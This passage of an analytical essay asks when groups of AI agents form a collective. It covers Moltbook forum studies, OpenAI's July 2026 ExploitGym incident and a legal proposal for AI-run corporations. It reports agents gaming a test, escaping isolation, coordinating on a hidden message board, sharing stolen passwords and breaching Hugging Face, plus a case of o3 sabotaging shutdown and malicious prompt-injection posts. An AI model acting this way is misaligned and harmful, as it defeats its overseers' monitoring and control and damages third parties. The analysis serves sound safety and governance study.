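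Li has better evidence of coordination among four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, which is 32 per cent of those collected in the initial period but only about 3 per cent of the 3.86 million that Moltbook recorded over the fortnight. The accounts posted almost all of their comments on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. They mostly chose new posts with few votes, where an early comment would be easy to see. Li infers that one person ran all four with a script, but concedes that the comments were more varied than one would expect from a single operator. Even so, treating the four as one actor is useful, because a comment from one predicts that another will follow within seconds.

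### Accounts as a population of their own

De Marzo and colleagues leave the owners out of their analysis and study the accounts as other researchers study Reddit users. Their data cover eight months, about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. Many of the patterns resemble those on human forums. A few posts attract a very large number of comments, and interest fades at a similar rate, with a ten-hour-old post getting roughly a tenth as many new comments per hour as a one-hour-old post. But upvotes rise more slowly with comments than they do on Reddit. Moltbook posts with ten times as many comments have only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

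This boundary is useful because nobody has to find out who wrote each post. The patterns are facts about the accounts whether agents or people posing as agents wrote the posts, so we cannot use them to determine which is responsible. They are not evidence of a common purpose either, since old posts also lose readers on human forums without anyone intending it.

Leaving out the owners and the platform also hides possible causes. De Marzo and colleagues say it is an open question why agents rarely upvoted. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that agents commented because the checklist had a step for commenting, and rarely upvoted because it had none for voting. This might explain at least the early weeks, but an observer who studies only the accounts would have no reason to look at the checklist. The number of accounts active each week also fell, from a peak of about 124,000 to less than a tenth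 of that. An observer cannot tell from the accounts' behaviour alone how much of the fall came from owners switching their agents off.

### Whether the owners belong inside

Luo and colleagues provide the best evidence for including owners in the collective. They matched 10,659 agents with their owners' X accounts and compared the two on 43 features, including topics, moral language, emotion and style. Agents resembled their owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. This also held for agents with no public biography, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use. But an agent with no biography may still have detailed instructions in its SOUL.md, which outsiders cannot read. Either way, the owner can influence a post without being present when the agent writes it, and a test based on timing would miss that influence.

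The owners do not fully explain the agents' behavior, though. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents and found that their posts only weakly matched their declared personalities, and that the match weakened as they interacted more. The agents also posted more after receiving many upvotes.

The people who run the forum have a large influence too. On 8 February, Moltbook limited what new accounts could do in their first 24 hours, and average first-day actions fell by 88 per cent. On 14 February, it told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the main section, and such posts there fell by 83 per cent. Zerhoudi and colleagues treat these changes as natural experiments. The forum's total activity was also falling, which accounts for some of the second drop, but thousands of owners are unlikely to have independently changed their instructions on the same days. A boundary that includes the owners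 but excludes whoever edits Moltbook's files would therefore attribute to the owners changes they did not make.

Meta agreed to buy the forum in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* reports that a Meta executive praised Moltbook for keeping agents "tethered to human owners". Linking an agent to its owner identifies someone to contact about the agent, but it doesn't show how much that person influences what the agent does.

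A reasonable rule is to include an owner when she helps keep the system's behaviour directed at its goal. While the crab prophet's owner is on holiday, the agent and its SOUL.md are enough to explain the sermons, just as the repair agent and its memory file were a useful unit. If she reads the replies every evening and rewrites the file whenever the agent fails to win converts, she belongs inside the boundary, because she makes some of the adjustments that make the system goal-directed. Whether an owner is included can therefore change from week to week.

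The shutdown is more useful for applying this rule than for identifying who wrote the posts. An owner who logged the agent back in was still helping to keep it going. Of the 629 accounts that Li judged autonomous in the initial period, 474 posted nothing in the later one, perhaps because their owners had only been experimenting and lost interest.

### Agents whose principals are fixed

On Moltbook, nobody can be sure what an owner asked their agent to do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) removed this uncertainty by using instructions the researchers wrote. It covers more than 2,500 recorded runs in which AI agents worked with other agents that represented different people or organisations. Each agent had private documents, an isolated workspace and a written brief naming the person or organisation it represented. The agents could communicate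 only through recorded messages. Some agents had the same interests, as when several specialists prepared a legal document, and others had opposing interests, as when a buyer negotiated with a seller.

In one task, a customer sought compensation from a supplier for a service failure. The two agents filed matching agreements for $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the outcome, which would be a complete success if the pair were judged as one team. But the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the failure, and the researchers gave it only 4 out of 10 for its conduct on behalf of its principal. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that each agent needs to be judged separately, by how well it serves its own principal's interests.

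The contract negotiations give another reason not to treat such pairs as single agents. Of 175 valid agreements, 73 left room to make one side better off without making the other worse off. A single agent pursuing both sides' interests competently would have taken those gains.

The researchers also tested whether buyers' agents would collude in simulated markets. No model colluded unless its instructions encouraged it, and even then some models consistently refused while others colluded in almost every market. The common purpose depended on both the instructions and the model, so an observer who included only one of these would miss part of the cause. These results do not prove that agents never collude spontaneously, since the tests covered only a few kinds of simulated market, not months of activity on an open forum. The principals were also fixed texts, whereas the owners on Moltbook could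 watch their agents and change their minds.

### Which common purposes remain

Even with the owners included, Moltbook is not one large collective. Some owners were promoting cryptocurrency, others may have been joking or testing their software, and their agents rarely worked together. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of the agents that wrote posts never commented in their own threads. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated in only about 3 per cent of cases.

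The evidence for a shared hostility to humans is especially weak. Li found such hostility in 0.43 per cent of posts before the shutdown and 0.06 per cent afterwards. If thousands of agents had been working to overthrow humanity, we would expect them to resume once they were back online. We would expect the same if their owners had been working with them, because the owners could have restarted the agents. Some accounts may have meant what they wrote, but each would have had its own aim rather than a shared one.

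Some smaller groups still share a purpose. The four commenting accounts probably had a common aim, and if Li is right, the person who ran the script belongs in that collective as the source of the aim. The same may be true of two spam campaigns that *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes, which reached about 5,000 posts in a single minute. Moltbook's operators also gave many agents a common task by putting it on the checklist. An agent that carried out the task served the operators' purpose as well as whatever its owner wanted.

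10a Labs argues that human instructions can also spread from agent to agent and produce outcomes that no single person controls. This is plausible, and could be dangerous even if the agents share no goal. About 1.5 per cent of the posts in its data were malicious, including attempts to steal passwords or to make other agents install harmful software. If such an attack succeeds, an agent may act for the attacker without its owner knowing. The collective that carries out the attack then includes the attacker and the hijacked agents, but not the agents' owners.

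## The OpenAI agent swarm of 2026: one agent or many

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI organised themselves during a test, although the company had meant each one to work alone. They look like a better candidate for a collective agent than anything on Moltbook, because they had similar tasks and a single owner, whereas Moltbook's agents had thousands of owners. The strength of the case depends on which agents, and how much of their surroundings, an observer counts as part of the collective.

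### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, to decide what safeguards they needed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of agents' runs. They reconstructed the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, one that was stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages for others in a software store they all used, and within hours more than 50 agents were posting there. In trying to cheat on the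 test, the agents escaped their isolation and broke into other organisations' computer systems, chiefly those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of one unreleased model, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) says thousands of agents collaborated on the board, more than Wijk and colleagues found.

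The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, including notes, tools and stolen passwords. Some looked for weaknesses, some searched for passwords, and others handed out work. The main organiser in the first days had the same task as the agent that started the board, but a much larger budget. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this organiser.

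Much of this effort was unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would also check how each agent got its flag. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so they could have submitted their flags and passed.

This mistake is evidence about the agents' goal. Agents that only wanted the flags would have stopped on the first night. These agents continued for days because they were trying to satisfy the scorer they imagined rather than the real one.

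### Five boundaries for one event

| Inside the boundary | Goal the evidence supports | What would have to change to prevent a repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | A passing score on its own task, by cheating if necessary | The model's training, its instructions and its scaffold |
| Every agent OpenAI launched | No common goal, only similar separate ones | Each agent's training, as above |
| The agents on the board, with their messages and files | A way to cheat that any of them could use | The means of communication, and the agents' readiness to follow one another |
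| These and the test environment | The same goal, with a better explanation of how it arose | The impossible tasks and the shared software store |
| These and OpenAI | Finding out what the models could do | Monitoring, and how staff pass on warnings |

Even a single agent has an uncertain boundary. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes an agent as a program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and then does it. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, describe an agent more broadly as a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools that "appears singular, but is a multitude" (quoted in Neely, 2026, *Agent networks*).

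OpenAI's follow-up tests support drawing the boundary around more than the model. A model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold and instructions that ChatGPT uses. The agents' memories are harder to place inside or outside the boundary. When an agent's virtual computer reset, the agent lost its recent memory, but its messages on the board survived, and some agents seem to have saved their notes there for this reason. For those agents the board served the same purpose as Otto's notebook, so a boundary around one agent and its memory may already include part of what it shared with the others.

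Most agents seem to have joined the attack to improve their own scores. Wijk and colleagues had an AI program classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. It classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 25 as following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. The program itself ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers did not check its classifications in detail. They also could not rule out that it had misled them elsewhere in the investigation.

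A common goal is harder to find if the boundary includes every agent OpenAI launched. Most of them never used the board. Some that found it refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI owned all the agents, but anyone who predicted that they would all work together to cheat would have been wrong.

The agents on the board, together with their messages and files, are a much better candidate. In one case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate that had a copy looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown so that others could object, and then restored the file. When the first agent came back, it thanked its teammate and left the file alone. The team lost a member and a piece of equipment and then went back to work, much as the crew of the *Palau* did after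 losing their gyrocompass.

The messages also contained information that no agent could have gained alone. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the scorer treats that answer. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped, which could help only the agents still running.

The agents often failed to coordinate, though. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One posted a risky proposal, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. OpenAI says the swarm was not perfectly coherent. The swarm can still count as a goal-directed collective, because a system can pursue a goal clumsily, but the incoherence makes its next move harder to predict.

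The test environment explains why these particular agents came together. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for help. Making the tasks solvable, or rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible, might therefore have kept the group from forming. But a cause of the group is not necessarily part of it. By the test of mutual manipulability, the message board is part of the group because the agents changed it and it changed what they did, but the list of tasks is not, because the agents' work didn't change it.

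The collective would have a different goal if it included OpenAI. The company wanted to measure its models accurately, and successful cheating would have ruined the measurement. Its staff also worked against the agents by erasing an earlier message board in July and later stopping the runs. An observer who wants to predict the cheating should therefore count OpenAI as part of the environment.

Yet OpenAI had the most power to prevent the incident, so the people who can prevent a collective's behaviour may be outside the collective. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise what was happening. The company also was not running its monitor of agents' reasoning on these tests, and it estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents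 got into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, isolated agents more strictly and begun training models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

### How commentators chose their unit

Christian List, interviewed by Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*, applies to AI the conditions for group agency that he developed with Pettit, and notes that a crowd moving through a public space does not meet them. The agents on the board nearly meet these conditions. Their notes described their situation, including the scorer's imaginary check, and hundreds of agents switched to the Hugging Face attack within hours when it looked more promising than their earlier projects. This makes them more adaptable than strangers who form a human chain to rescue a swimmer, but they worked together for only a few days on a narrow range of problems.

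When Franklin asks whether recent incidents show early signs of group agency, List discusses the benefits of pooling many answers. The political scientist Nicholas Miller took students' multiple-choice exams and invented an extra student who always chose the class's most common answer to each question. This student scored much higher than the real students' average. The invented student is not an agent, so a group can outperform its members merely because someone has combined their answers. Evidence that the July agents achieved more together therefore does not by itself show that they had a collective goal.

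In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm. He says members of a swarm react to their neighbours, as birds in a flock do, while members of a tribe also copy one another's customs, make sacrifices for the group and maintain institutions that outlast individuals.

Several of Wijk and colleagues' findings support him. About 25,000 messages were addressed to particular agents, whereas a bird reacts to whichever neighbours are closest. Agents also copied customs. Two of them separately came up with personal mailboxes, and a later agent looked at another's mailbox and deliberately set one up the same way. The institutions were less impressive. After a case of mistaken identity, agents began signing messages to prove who had sent them, but by 13 July only about 19 had announced a signature,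 and at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

In every case of record tampering that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated reason was to fool the automated scorer. The tampering consisted of small tests, and they saw no agent succeed in changing a record after the fact. So Morris goes too far when he says that the agents rewrote their records to manage their reputation, as human communities do.

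In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that well-behaved agents may lose out to others unless something in their shared environment penalises bad behaviour. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten carry on and return with the only catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time. They call a population of agents an "unruly swarm" if making each agent safe separately would not let anyone predict how the population behaves.

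This explanation fits the agents' training better than it fits the events of July. Cheating earned them no extra marks in July, because OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the flags they already had. But OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating.

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) wants governments to outlaw large swarms because people can keep track of perhaps ten agents at most. Such a ban needs a rule for deciding which agents belong to the same swarm. A limit of ten agents per team would not have restricted the agents in July, because OpenAI had officially assigned each of them to work alone.

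Many of these writers are asking different questions, so they could accept the same account of July and still draw different boundaries. List asks who is accountable for harm that nobody can trace to a particular person. A court can make a company pay, but it is less clear how anyone would punish a group of AI agents. Neely would make a named person accountable for the whole system. Bratton and colleagues ask where new abilities will come from, and expect groups of agents to surpass any single model.

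Bariach and Law think that agents do not yet have the norms and reputations that restrain people, whereas Morris thinks that the July agents developed norms within days. The evidence suggests that these agents had norms for working together but only weak ones for protecting outsiders. One agent asked the board for consent before emailing a dataset's owner to request access, and another objected because this would deceive a real person. However, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

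Baronchelli and Morris also disagree about what goals the agents had. Baronchelli, writing in *AI* before OpenAI published its full report, counts the models, their memory, tools, incentives and means of communication as one system, but says the agents pursued only the objective OpenAI gave them. Morris thinks they became loyal to a community. Baronchelli's view explains the agents' interest in the scorer, but OpenAI later found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were looking for anything that might be useful to the group.

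Baronchelli also treats the second message board as an adaptation by the collective after OpenAI removed the first. But OpenAI had erased the messages and launched new agents, so the founders of the second board probably knew nothing about the first. The two groups consisted of similar models in similar circumstances. To explain why a second board appeared, an observer should look at how OpenAI trained those models, whether or not the two groups count as one collective.

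### What an assigned task can show

Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, describes the July agents as "one population with one owner". Common ownership shows who could have switched the agents off and who should compensate Hugging Face, but it is much weaker evidence about their goals. OpenAI also owned the agents that refused to help, and the agents in the attack did not share OpenAI's goal of accurate testing. From 13 July, agents even broke into more of OpenAI's own systems.

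A common task would be better evidence, but the agents did not quite have one. Each had to attack its assigned program, so they shared only a type of goal, like students who each want to pass their own exam. Davenport mentions that OpenAI later put about 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematics problem. An observer could name that group's members and goal before seeing any results, which would prevent gerrymandering the group to fit the results. But an agent that helped another would also be doing its own job, so its help would not show whether it cared about the group's success apart from its instructions. If the scaffold divided the work, the coordination might also be better evidence about the scaffold's designers than about the agents.

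Nobody had told the agents to cooperate in July, so they were not following a plan of OpenAI's. The remaining explanations are that each agent used the board for its own benefit or that the agents had learned to cooperate during training. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to one another, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of this. Training may well explain why the agents were so willing to help, but they could still have had a common goal, because goals can also come from training.

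Help is better evidence against simple self-interest when it puts the helper at a disadvantage. Many agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of passing, so that others could learn from the result. One agent agreed to end its run early for this purpose, even though it had a very large budget left.

The agents that cooperated often gave up less than it appears. That agent had already seen its flag in a way it thought would disqualify it, and it reasoned that its chances might be close to zero. Organisers deliberately recruited agents that were about to run out of budget. The agent that first proposed collecting information after submission removed its own attempt at the last minute, because it estimated that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Unassigned cooperation is therefore better evidence of a collective goal than an assigned task, but mainly when the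 members give up something they could still have had.

A further experiment could test whether the agents were pursuing only their own scores or also a group goal. Researchers could repeat the test in a secure environment and, once a message board had formed, prove to the agents that the scorer accepted any correct flag. Agents pursuing only their own scores would submit their flags and stop. If the agents instead kept collecting passwords and access for one another, that would be strong evidence of a further goal. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model, so outside researchers cannot run this experiment on it. They could run it on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model made up only about one in twenty of the attackers and might behave differently without the main model.

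## Copies of a model on a home network: fixing the boundary by law

After the July attack, Hugging Face at least knew that all the agents belonged to OpenAI. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a smaller offence that nobody can trace. They want the law to fix in advance which AI systems count as one actor, so that people don't have to argue about it after something goes wrong.

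In 2030, the Claude app on a user's phone offers to speed up her internet connection, and she taps "Yes". Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the connection, while others consult a service that runs on GPT-7, a rival company's model. Small agents running the open model Qwen probe the router's settings and survey nearby access points. Alexa, which runs the devices in the house, coordinates with them. Twenty minutes later, Alexa reports that the connection could be 60 per cent better and offers to explain how, but the user declines.

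Three months later, two FBI agents knock on her door. Her network has been connecting through other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. One or more AI systems found weak security settings and entered default passwords, which the FBI agents call a felony. Claude investigates and reports that the Qwen agents consulted MeshBoost, a mapping service that itself uses AI, and that the Claude and GPT-7 agents then worked out new configurations together. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, but nobody admits to running it. The Qwen agents no longer exist, MeshBoost supposedly only passes on what its users provide, and the remaining systems all report that they followed the user's instructions.

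### Counting the actors

Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors this story contains. The eighteen Claudes could be one actor because they began as identical copies, or eighteen because each had its own task and memory. The GPT-7 agents could be separate actors because another company made their model, or belong with the Claudes because they worked so closely together. The Qwen agents may be simple enough to count only as equipment, like the protractor on the *Palau*. Everything that worked on the connection could even be a single actor.

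People are much easier to count than AI systems because a person's body, mind and motivation go together. Jan Kulveit points out in *The Pando Problem* that when we read about Reinhold Messner climbing Everest, we don't ask which of the three reached the top. In AI systems they can be separated, and Kulveit finds plants a better comparison. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah that grow from one root system. Felling one trunk leaves the others standing, so a single trunk and the whole grove are both individuals, in different senses.

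Copying also makes the boundary harder to draw, because a developer can copy a model's weights alone, its weights and instructions, or both of these and its entire conversation so far. If two copies both have the full conversation, there is no more reason to call one the original than the other. An agent that lasts for years may gradually acquire new weights, instructions and memories without any obvious point at which it becomes a different agent. An investigator could change one copy and watch the other, as Doubrovinski proposes for patterns in a cellular automaton. That would show that the copies are separate, but not whether they are working towards the same goal.

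| What counts as one actor | Result for the home network |
| --- | --- |
| Everything with the same weights | One actor for all 18 Claudes, and one for all the Qwen agents |
| Each instance | 18 Claudes, plus every running copy of the other models |
| Each conversation | One actor for the Claudes if the copies continued the user's conversation, or 18 if each began with fresh instructions |
| Each persona | One Claude, which may include build 3847.20b, whatever model it runs on |
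| Everything with the same goal | One actor if all the systems wanted only a faster connection, or more if some had another aim |

The best rule for counting actors depends on the purpose of the count. Suppose a company has one instance of a model write its software and another instance check the code for security holes. Counting instances gives two actors, so the check looks independent. Counting sets of weights gives one, which is more accurate here because the checker will share any blind spot that the writer acquired in training. But if the company wants to know which instance knew about a particular hole, it should count instances, since the checker may never have seen the writer's notes.

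Even "the same weights" is an ambiguous test. Arbel and colleagues mention that Alexa currently runs on a custom version of Claude. Alexa and Claude are one actor if a common origin in training is enough, but probably two if their weights must match exactly.

Personas do not correspond one-to-one with models. Kulveit notes that a single model could play both a helpful character called Claude and a sneaky one he calls Fraud. He also thinks developers could probably train a different model to play Claude fairly well. A persona matters to someone who is used to talking to it, but it is of little use to the FBI, because any model can call itself Claude.

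Arbel and colleagues prefer to count by shared goals, because they want penalties to change behaviour. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and authorities who blame Anna whenever either twin does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop doing wrong. If both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's offences and give her own money to Betty before a court can take it. To deter Betty, the authorities must punish her alone if the twins have separate goals, and both twins if they share one.

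Goals are hard to observe because nobody can read them off a model's weights, and two agents may behave alike for different reasons. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. They may be right, but the message also made the shutdown sound final. A fairer comparison would use an equally dramatic message that did not mention copies.

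### Thin and thick identity

*Thin identity* ties each act of an AI system to a human principal, as banking rules tie each account to a known customer. On the home network, it would show who was running build 3847.20b, but not whether that agent and the user's eighteen Claudes were pursuing one goal. *Thick identity* sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalise the units themselves.

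Arbel and colleagues think that thin identity is necessary but not enough. A principal may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, or may have had no practical way to prevent the harm. They compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who murders several people. Walmart could sometimes have prevented the crime by hiring or supervising more carefully, but the employee could always have chosen not to commit it. A law that punished only Walmart would give the employee, who had the most control over the crime, no legal reason not to commit it.

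Another option is to give each AI agent an identifier. Arbel and colleagues think the approach in *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) could provide thin identity but not thick. Police can similarly use a number plate to find a car's owner, but not to learn where the driver wanted to go. Identifiers can also be easy to create in large numbers. One man said his agent had registered at least 500,000 accounts on Moltbook.

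### How an A-corp works

Arbel and colleagues propose to provide both kinds of identity through the *algorithmic corporation*, or *A-corp*, a company that people own and AI systems run. It would work as follows:

1. A person registers the A-corp and discloses that she owns it. If she sells it, the new owner must record the change publicly.
2. The A-corp receives a unique number and a pair of digital keys. The private key produces signatures, which anyone can check against the public key in a national registry but cannot forge.
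3. The owner gives the private key to an AI manager. The manager can then spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
4. The manager issues tokens with limited powers to other AI systems. One Claude may inspect network settings but not change them, another may spend up to $100, and the Qwen agents may only look at nearby routers and take notes.
5. Anyone who deals with the A-corp checks that the signature is valid and that the token covers the transaction. If it doesn't, the transaction fails, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit.
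6. The law treats everything that an AI system does with a valid token as the A-corp's own act. If the act causes harm, the victim can sue the A-corp and collect damages from its property.

This would avoid many of the membership disputes that arise in ordinary companies. Nobody could defend an A-corp by arguing that one of its AI workers exceeded its orders, because the worker would have no separate legal existence. Nobody would have to decide whether the Claude that signed on Monday is the same agent that signed on Tuesday. The owner would normally risk only her investment, though a court could hold her personally liable if, for example, she had used the A-corp to hide a fraud.

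However, the scheme has a gap in the home network case. Logging in to a router with a default password doesn't require an A-corp's signature. The record of tokens might show who hired MeshBoost, but not who typed in the defence contractor's password, so an AI manager using someone else's network has a reason not to sign anything.

Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough, since accident victims don't choose whom they deal with and some customers prefer not to ask whether an agent is registered. They would eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps in public, and businesses to check the agents' credentials. These requirements would stop an unregistered agent from buying something, but not from getting into an unsecured router.

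### Why the legal boundary might match a goal

So far the A-corp provides only thin identity, but Arbel and colleagues make the bolder claim that A-corps will become units with coherent goals, even if nobody outside knows what those goals are. They start from what they call the *resource constraint thesis*. An agent needs resources to achieve almost any goal, and an AI agent needs computing power to run at all. If A-corps hold these resources, an AI manager has to be careful about whom it trusts with them.

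In one example, a user asks one Claude to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. Suppose the A-corp has $500, enough for one flight, and the Istanbul Claude holds the private key. If it gives the Copenhagen Claude full powers, the Copenhagen Claude may spend the money on its own flight, and the Istanbul Claude will have no legal remedy. The Istanbul Claude can safely let the Copenhagen Claude compare the prices of cars to the airport, then extend its powers as trust grows. The Copenhagen Claude may accept these terms because it has no money of its own. Broad powers should therefore go to AI systems that share the manager's goals, and narrow powers to the rest, so that the A-corp as a whole pursues what its manager wants.

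Some managers will choose badly. AI systems with conflicting goals will then compete to spend the A-corp's money on their own projects until it can no longer pay for the computers they run on. Arbel and colleagues expect this to eliminate A-corps whose AI systems have conflicting goals and leave those whose systems have compatible ones. They also expect A-corps to obey the law even if none of their AI systems has that as a goal, because paying damages would leave less money for the goals the systems do have.

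### Whether the argument holds

The threat of damages deters an A-corp only if it has enough to lose. Suppose that skipping a safety check saves $2,000 but brings a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage. An A-corp with $2 million has an expected loss of $100,000, so it should do the check. An A-corp with $5,000 can lose only that amount, so its expected loss is $500, which is less than the $2,000 it saves by skipping the check. A court might make the owner of such an underfunded company pay, but that would rely on thin identity. An agent whose task is about to end also has little reason to protect money for later.

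The certificates also have to be secure. Banks and web browsers already rely on the same kind of cryptography, but a thief doesn't have to break it if he can steal the key. The OpenAI agents collected and shared stolen passwords in July. Anyone who stole an A-corp's private key could spend its money and commit offences in its name, and the law would attribute all of this to the A-corp. The legal boundary would then include an agent working against everyone else inside it.

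Managers must also be able to tell which AI systems share their goals. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an AI system might examine its own goals and infer that exact copies have the same ones. They add that having the same goal isn't enough if the goal refers to the agent itself. A climber who wants to reach the summit is not satisfied when a friend gets there, and a Claude that wanted to be the one who helps the user would compete with its copies. A manager can judge other models, or copies with different instructions, only by their behaviour. Granting only limited permissions at first limits the harm from careless agents, but it helps less against an agent that behaves well until it has more power.

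Selection is supposed to correct such mistakes, but it takes time. Suppose 100 new A-corps start every month, and 20 of them have managers with conflicting goals. Each month, 10 per cent of the conflicted A-corps and 2 per cent of the others fail. In the long run there will be 20 / 0.10 = 200 conflicted A-corps and 80 / 0.02 = 4,000 others, so selection reduces the conflicted share from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. But if the number of new A-corps grows by 20 per cent a month, the conflicted share settles at about 15 per cent, because more of the A-corps are new and have had little time to fail.

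Bankruptcy is also a poor test of unity. A rich owner can keep an A-corp going for years even if its members work against each other, and an A-corp whose members work together may still fail because nobody wants what it sells. Arbel and colleagues cite human companies as proof that this kind of selection works, but many companies survive with departments that work against each other.

Even in A-corps that survive, the members may not all share a single goal. Arbel and colleagues accept that low-level AI workers may have goals of their own, and might work in return for using some of the A-corp's resources as they like. The group with a shared goal would then be the managers rather than the whole A-corp. The owner may belong in that group too, because she can take out the profits or close the A-corp if she dislikes what it does.

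The legal boundary may also be too narrow. Copies of one model could manage thousands of A-corps. If the copies all pursued the same outcome, regardless of which A-corp achieved it, they would be like the twins who share a goal, and fining one A-corp would do little to deter the rest. The copies might not need to communicate to coordinate. Kulveit argues that an AI system that expects similar systems to reason as it does can treat its own choice as evidence of theirs, which may be enough. He illustrates this with a person who holds a toothpick in each hand and makes the hands fence. It is hard to turn this into a real fight, because the person knows each hand's moves in advance.

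This possibility weakens one of Arbel and colleagues' replies to their critics, who object that an A-corp might behave well until it was rich enough to stop. Arbel and colleagues answer that misaligned agents would seek resources anyway, and that A-corps would at least keep those resources where courts can see and confiscate them. They add that lawful income would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would defend a legal order from which they profit. The point about visible resources is good, but other A-corps are a much weaker safeguard if copies of the same model manage most of them.

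Other critics may object that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain. Arbel and colleagues answer that a penalty only has to make an agent's goal harder to achieve. They have also built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. The simulation is some evidence that a model can respond to a penalty, but it is not evidence that a changing collection of models will respond as a unit.

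They also discuss the fear that A-corps would own much of the economy and leave people with little power. They reply that the profits from automation will go to somebody in any case, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors. This reply depends on people keeping their political power after losing much of their economic power.

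### Liability without a goal

A court can hold an A-corp liable without knowing whether it has a goal. Suppose an A-corp's only manager is a timer that pays the rent on the first of each month. If the timer pays the wrong landlord, the A-corp owes the money. The timer isn't goal-directed, because it doesn't adjust what it does to bring about a result, and making the A-corp liable doesn't change that.

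Someone would still have to test whether an A-corp has a goal. A regulator could raise the penalty for using other people's networks and see whether the A-corp became more careful, or switch off one AI manager and see whether the rest took over its work. Registration would make such tests easier by fixing the members in advance. An A-corp could remain fully liable even if it showed no sign of having a goal.

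Registration also defines survival precisely. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, an A-corp survives as long as it legally exists, even if its owner shuts down one of its instances. This is easy to check, but the AI systems inside may care about a different kind of survival. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. The promise will reassure a model that cares about its weights, but not an instance that cares about finishing its own conversation. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an instance might resist shutdown even though its A-corp would continue.

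### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create companies run by AI agents. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues compare the bill with their own proposal. An automated company would have to state in its charter that it is automated and include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and its assets would be available to pay for harm its agents caused. But the bill provides no registry of digital keys and doesn't require the company to disclose who ultimately owns it. The user whose network broke the law could sue such a company only after showing that its agents were responsible.

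An A-corp always has a human owner, whereas the Argentine "non-human corporation" could exist without shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that even the most autonomous version would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation. These people would provide some thin identity, but the promoter's liability might not cover decisions that AI agents make years later.

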